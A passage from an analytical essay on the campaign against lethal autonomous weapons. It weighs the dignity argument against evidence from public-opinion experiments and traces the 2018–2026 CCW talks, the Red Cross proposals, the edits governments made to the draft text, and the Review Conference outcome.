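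This does not show that opposition has shrunk since the earlier Ipsos polls, because the question is different and the words "defence system" and "enemy units" are gentler than a description of a machine that hunts people. To examine the reasons behind the ratings, Jungherr and colleagues asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly tended to rate the fully autonomous system lower, but their agreement had almost no connection with overall support for the six uses. That fits the dignity argument, which does not apply to software that reads satellite images. But people's opinion of AI's benefits to society predicted their rating of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as agreement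 with these statements did. A campaign about dignity may therefore have to compete with people's views of AI in everyday life.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Polls cannot easily separate people who object to autonomous weapons on principle from people who expect the weapons to fail. Researchers can separate the two groups in an experiment by telling some participants that the weapons work well.

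Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, published an early survey in 2016. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva, he summed up the result as "public opposition to autonomous weapons is contextual". Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Carpenter objected, in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), that he had told people about possible advantages, such as greater effectiveness or protection for their own soldiers, but not about possible drawbacks. Her criticism is fair if the aim is to learn what the public thinks after hearing both sides. It does not refute the narrower finding that opposition weakens when people hear a military reason for the weapons.

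Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, came closer to testing Rosert and Sauer's claim. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a drone whose remote pilot selects the targets or one that selects targets autonomously. Some participants learned nothing about accuracy, and others read how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents.

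Only 7% of people given no information about accuracy preferred the autonomous drone. Among people who read that both drones carried the same risk, the odds of choosing it were roughly double, which implies a share of about 13%. Among people who read that the piloted drone was somewhat more likely to hit civilians, the odds were about ten times those in the equal-risk group, which implies a share of around 60%. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage further had no significant additional effect.

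These results are good news for the campaign as long as people believe the machine is no better than a pilot. When the risks were equal, most participants still wanted a human to choose the target, so their preference was not only about accuracy. When the machine was safer, roughly 60% switched to it, but some 40% did not, even though they had read that the piloted drone put more civilians in danger. Some of them may have been acting on principle, and others may not have believed the figures. When the researchers asked a separate group of 300 people to guess the risk of hitting the wrong target, the average estimate was 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

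Most participants, then, were willing to give up human control if keeping it meant more civilian deaths, whereas the rule Rosert and Sauer proposed in 2019 was absolute. But the experiment also supports their warning against relying on arguments about machine error, because many more people chose the machine when it was the more accurate option.

A month after the main experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues questioned 836 of the same people about dignity. Those who cared more about it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, one of the three statements they rated, "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", comes close to restating that preference, which weakens the evidence that concern for dignity explains it. Many people also seemed willing to set their concern aside when the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

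The word "dignity" meant little to participants in another survey, of 1,037 Americans. Although 41% said that being killed by the autonomous drone's program was less ethical than being killed by a human pilot, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones. In written answers, some people objected that computers have no compassion or said that killing "needs to be done by human hands", but the researchers found nobody who clearly connected these views with dignity. Campaigners might do better to keep Rosert and Sauer's reasoning but replace the word "dignity" with language closer to the participants' own, such as "a person should decide".

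Rosendorf and colleagues advise campaigners to combine the moral argument with warnings about accidents. Their evidence supports that more than it supports putting dignity first, but it is not conclusive, because none of these experiments compared support for a treaty between people given the dignity argument and people given the argument about civilians. Most people have also never heard the philosophical case, and they might find it persuasive if somebody made it well.

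The 2023 results also come from Americans, who were judging a strike on insurgents. A newer experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Mind over Metal*, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for using autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries. Germany's constitution opens with human dignity, and if dignity mattered more to Germans, they might have been less willing to change their minds than Americans or Brazilians. The summary doesn't report such a difference.

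### Why military powers may not be listening

Public opinion helps a campaign only if governments respond to it. The states furthest ahead with autonomous weapons may judge a treaty mainly by its effect on their security. On this view, both the legal and the ethical case address the wrong audience, and campaigners should explain to the United States, China and Russia why limits would make them safer.

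Sauer's 2021 article gives this objection considerable support. Blinding lasers, he writes, were an exotic niche weapon that states could give up without losing much military capability, and other weapons could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions. Armed forces expect far more from autonomy. It would let one person direct dozens or hundreds of weapons, keep them working when an enemy jams communications, and remove the delay between a distant operator's command and the weapon's response. India also hopes to use it to catch up with richer militaries. The laser ban is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appears, since governments may have accepted the moral argument partly because they had so little to give up.

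Sauer appeals to the military powers' own security interests. Autonomy depends mostly on software, which rivals can copy or steal, so no country is likely to keep its lead for long. By the count he cites, 38 countries already had armed drones, as did several non-state groups. He also fears that autonomous weapons could start wars nobody chose. Automated trading programs sometimes react to one another in ways their designers did not foresee and crash a market within moments. Opposing weapons could react to one another in the same way and launch missiles. In a war game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve, and in one case the forces launched an attack the players had not intended. Sauer contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's report of American missile launches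 to be a false alarm.

These arguments also cover weapons aimed only at other machines, which the dignity argument leaves out. But fear can push a country to arm. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to support its military use less, but found that they supported it slightly more. One explanation they offer is that such people do not want their country to fall behind its rivals, though their survey could not test this. A defence ministry might reason similarly. If the enemy's weapons react at machine speed, slower ones look like a liability unless the ministry can be sure the enemy is obeying the treaty. Checking would be hard because, as Sauer says, nobody can tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input.

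This difficulty affects the dignity argument less. A government that accepts the argument has a reason not to let machines choose whom to kill, whatever its rivals do, although it may not act on that reason if it expects to lose a war as a result. Sauer used both arguments in 2021 but put strategy before dignity, reversing the advice he and Rosert had given campaigners two years earlier. He was writing about what the CCW's member states should agree to, and their defence ministries may need different reasons from those that persuade voters.

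## What happened in the Geneva talks and in the campaign, 2018 to 2026

When Rosert and Sauer made their case in 2019, dignity had little place in the official talks. They noted that in 2018 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had listed ten possible guiding principles for autonomous weapons. Five dealt with law and none mentioned dignity. The group has since produced a series of drafts, and its members adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

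One objection to Rosert and Sauer's advice is that arguments from dignity were never likely to make much progress in the CCW, which deals with IHL, where dignity carries little weight. They replied that the UN has other forums, and events have partly supported them. In May 2025 states held informal consultations outside the CCW. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) has a separate session on ethical considerations, alongside sessions on law, humanitarian concerns, security and technology. But work on the text of an agreement stayed in Geneva.

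### The campaign's language

In 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was still warning mainly about mistakes and civilian deaths. Its website, which carries the November 2026 announcement *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, now lists "digital dehumanisation" among the campaign's issues and explains it as "how technology reduces human value". This is close to Rosert and Sauer's objection that a machine reduces its victim to a data point, although it covers technology in general and does not use the word "dignity".

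The campaign sometimes uses the word "dignity". In a statement dated 12 May, *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), Stop Killer Robots praised a conference that Austria had hosted in 2024, saying governments there had shown the will to set legal boundaries that "preserve human dignity". That September, Elizabeth Minor spoke to the Geneva experts on the campaign's behalf and urged them to "reject the automation of killing" and keep meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

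The campaign still raises the risk to civilians. When the talks ended badly in November 2026, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Magnus Løvold, who follows the talks in a newsletter, quoted her in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The campaign seems to have added an argument about dehumanisation to its older one about civilians without putting the new argument first, but a few statements are not enough to establish how often it used each.

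### The Red Cross and weapons that target people

The Red Cross has come closest to turning the dignity argument into a rule. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes exact wording. States would not develop or use a weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty, so the Red Cross is modelling its proposal on an existing ban.

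This rule would forbid the drone in the earlier example, which searches 20 square kilometres for enemy soldiers. It would allow the unmanned patrol vessel if its software recognised warships rather than sailors, even though the sailors would still die. In a second proposed rule, the Red Cross would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A bus that briefly carries soldiers would not qualify, because it might be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck.

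When the Red Cross first called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, in 2021, it cited both ethics and the law. In its 2026 paper, it mentions ethical concerns only in passing and bases its argument on the risks. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians, or fighters who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which under human rights law may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

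The first of these reasons has the weakness that worried Rosert and Sauer, because it would be less persuasive if machines could reliably recognise a surrender. The danger that the weapons will spread does not depend on their making errors. An accurate weapon might even appeal more to a government that wanted to use it against its own citizens.

Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on targeting people, but did not insist on it in the final round of talks. Bonnie Docherty, who had argued from dignity and the Martens Clause in 2018, did not mention dignity when she spoke for the organisation on 1 September 2026. In her statement, which Human Rights Watch published as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), she asked governments to adopt the existing draft or a stronger one, and said that a ban on targeting people and references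 to human rights law "can wait for negotiations".

### Human control in the experts' draft

The draft that Docherty defended came out of three years of work. In 2023 the CCW's parties asked the group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair then wrote a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not contain the word "dignity".

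The draft's prohibitions come from international humanitarian law. It bars states from using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects that states cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also bars them from aiming the weapons at civilians. The draft does not forbid a weapon from selecting soldiers as targets.

Moral considerations appear in two places in the draft. The first is a version of the Martens Clause that covers combatants as well as civilians. This is the closest the draft comes to dignity, although Rosert and Sauer had advised campaigners not to lead with the clause. Its inclusion is weak evidence of a change in attitudes, because the clause was already in the CCW's preamble. The second is a recommendation that commanders ensure "due regard for ethical considerations", without specifying them.

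Human control, the second of Rosert and Sauer's 2020 recommendations, is much more prominent in the draft, which states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed and lists ways to provide it. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon should not significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement.

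But the draft requires control in order to ensure compliance with international law. An obligation based on dignity would require a person to decide on each killing even if the machine complied with the law perfectly. The unmanned vessel's operators, for example, could confine it to one stretch of ocean for a week, let it attack only warships and keep the means to switch it off. That would probably satisfy the draft, even if they judged none of the attacks individually.

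The December draft included one measure that might have protected soldiers on foot. It recommended that states limit the targets of autonomous weapons to military objects. Read literally, this excludes people. But the measure's stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, and the chair had removed it by the summer of 2026.

### What governments changed in the last week

The experts held their final session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A machine transcript of one afternoon's debate on the human role, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records statements by 24 governments, the Red Cross and a legal institute. None of them used the word "dignity", but several raised moral concerns. Panama's delegate warned against crossing a "dangerous moral red line", repeating an appeal that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red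 Cross had made a week earlier (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Sri Lanka's delegate said that machines cannot do the kind of reasoning needed to recognise a surrender or weigh civilian harm, and wanted human judgement to come first so that control would enforce "moral and legal reasoning".

Other governments resisted even the mild reference to ethics. Israel's delegate found it confusing to combine legal and ethical assessments with the chain of command, and asked to delete everything in that passage after its first sentence. The United Arab Emirates would accept the reference if nobody could read it as creating legal obligations. China wanted to cut the second half of the passage, apparently including the words on ethics, arguing that countries understand responsibility differently. According to the United Nations transcript for 3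 September, the chair responded by splitting the passage into two items, one on the chain of command and one containing the rest, which he kept because many delegations considered it essential.

A longer dispute concerned word order. The draft had called for "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed changing this to "control and human judgement". Pakistan's delegate objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine might control itself. The worry had some basis, because Finland's delegate argued in the same debate that an autonomous weapon's own "self-control" could call off an attack after its operators no longer could.

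Israel and Britain supported the new order. Israel's delegate said people could take the old phrase to mean that someone must control the weapon continuously, while Britain's said that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control. China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka preferred the old phrase. Norway called it "already a major concession", and Belgium recalled that it and many others had first demanded *meaningful* human control. Both were still willing to accept the reversal as part of a wider compromise.

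Norway's delegate gave three reasons for insisting on human control. The first was that people should keep a central role in the use of force, and the other two concerned applying the law and acting on the result. The first reason is probably as close as any government in this debate came to treating human control as valuable in itself. Australia's delegate, by contrast, called human control a means of complying with IHL and not a distinct legal obligation.

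By the last day the text had the new order. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate said for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard. So Rosert and Sauer's second recommendation succeeded mainly in the wording. Governments accepted that people must exercise judgement, but several did so on the understanding that they were taking on no new duty.

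The legal safeguards did not fare well either. The South Korean newsweekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the chair's draft of June 2026 in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article whose headline asks whether a lower threshold for human control will bring disaster. It found that negotiators had removed:

- the ban on using weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate and limit
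- the requirement that states be able to predict, trace and explain what a weapon does
- the rule against making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully
- the limit on how many attacks a weapon may carry out by itself.

Israel's delegate argued that IHL requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The American delegate thought the ban on unpredictable effects repeated another paragraph. The Austrian delegate was baffled, because the ban had long been in the text and only reflected existing law. These cuts make it harder to attribute the absence of dignity from the text to a weakness specific to the dignity argument, since some governments were also unwilling to repeat rules that others considered already binding on them.

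Under the report's definition, which Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the weapon must be able to find and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The target need not be a person, so a weapon that recognises tanks can qualify because it may kill their crews. Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but thinks the definition leaves important questions open, such as which sensors in a network count as part of the weapon. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not reflect all the progress the experts had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

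### The Review Conference

The CCW's Review Conference in November was to decide whether to begin those negotiations. Support looked broad beforehand, as 163 countries had voted for a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee in Geneva, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol ready by 2028.

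The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" at the end. States instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status to a later meeting. They set a deadline of 2028.

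Rosert and Sauer's third recommendation, that the CCW's parties vote by majority, would have removed Russia's veto. The parties did not follow it, and they also wrote consensus into the new mandate. The consensus rule had already affected the experts' report, since Norway, Belgium and others accepted wording they disliked so that everyone would agree.

A vote might have been close, however. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 52%). That would have been just enough for a simple majority of all parties, but a two-thirds majority, the threshold in the landmine negotiations, would have required 86.

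### What the supporters support

In 2020 Rosert and Sauer counted 30 states in favour of a ban. In 2026 the campaign counted 98 in favour of a legally binding instrument. These counts don't show that support more than tripled, because they measure support for different things.

| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | A ban on autonomous weapons | Rosert and Sauer |
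| August 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiating on the basis of the experts' text | Stop Killer Robots |
| October 2026 | 163 | A General Assembly committee resolution | Løvold |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |

A binding instrument could ban all autonomous weapons, or ban a few and regulate the rest. A government that only wanted to write existing IHL into a new protocol could be one of the 98 without sharing the aims of the 30. Voting for a General Assembly resolution commits a government to even less, because such resolutions are not binding.

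These governments give mostly legal arguments. In September 2025, Brazil read out the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate. Automated Decision Research tracks the growing count in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In the statement, the countries praise the draft for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting others, and for strengthening compliance with international law, "in particular" IHL.

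The growth in support is therefore little evidence for or against the dignity argument. It fits better with Rosert and Sauer's advice to stop demanding a ban on a whole category of weapon, since many more governments have come to support rules that fall short of a ban. Events probably mattered too. In September 2026, Panama's delegate observed that the talks had begun as a preventive measure and that armed forces were now using the weapons.

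### Did Rosert and Sauer have any influence?

The campaign moved some way in the direction that Rosert and Sauer recommended, but others had argued for it before them. Heyns and Goose had both appealed to dignity by 2014. A later Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons and human rights builds on *Shaking the Foundations*, which the organization published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic in 2014, five years before Rosert and Sauer's first article. Article 36 and several governments were also demanding human control well before Rosert and Sauer recommended writing it into IHL.

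The two most relevant papers from the final talks, the ICRC's working paper and Docherty's statement, do not mention Rosert and Sauer. The ICRC refers instead to its own earlier position and to material from the UN's human rights office. These omissions are only weak evidence against influence, because diplomats and campaigners rarely cite academic articles. Sauer also belongs to an organisation that helped found the campaign, so he could have persuaded colleagues in conversation. The documents show at most that Rosert and Sauer turned an argument that parts of the movement were already making into a clear strategy.
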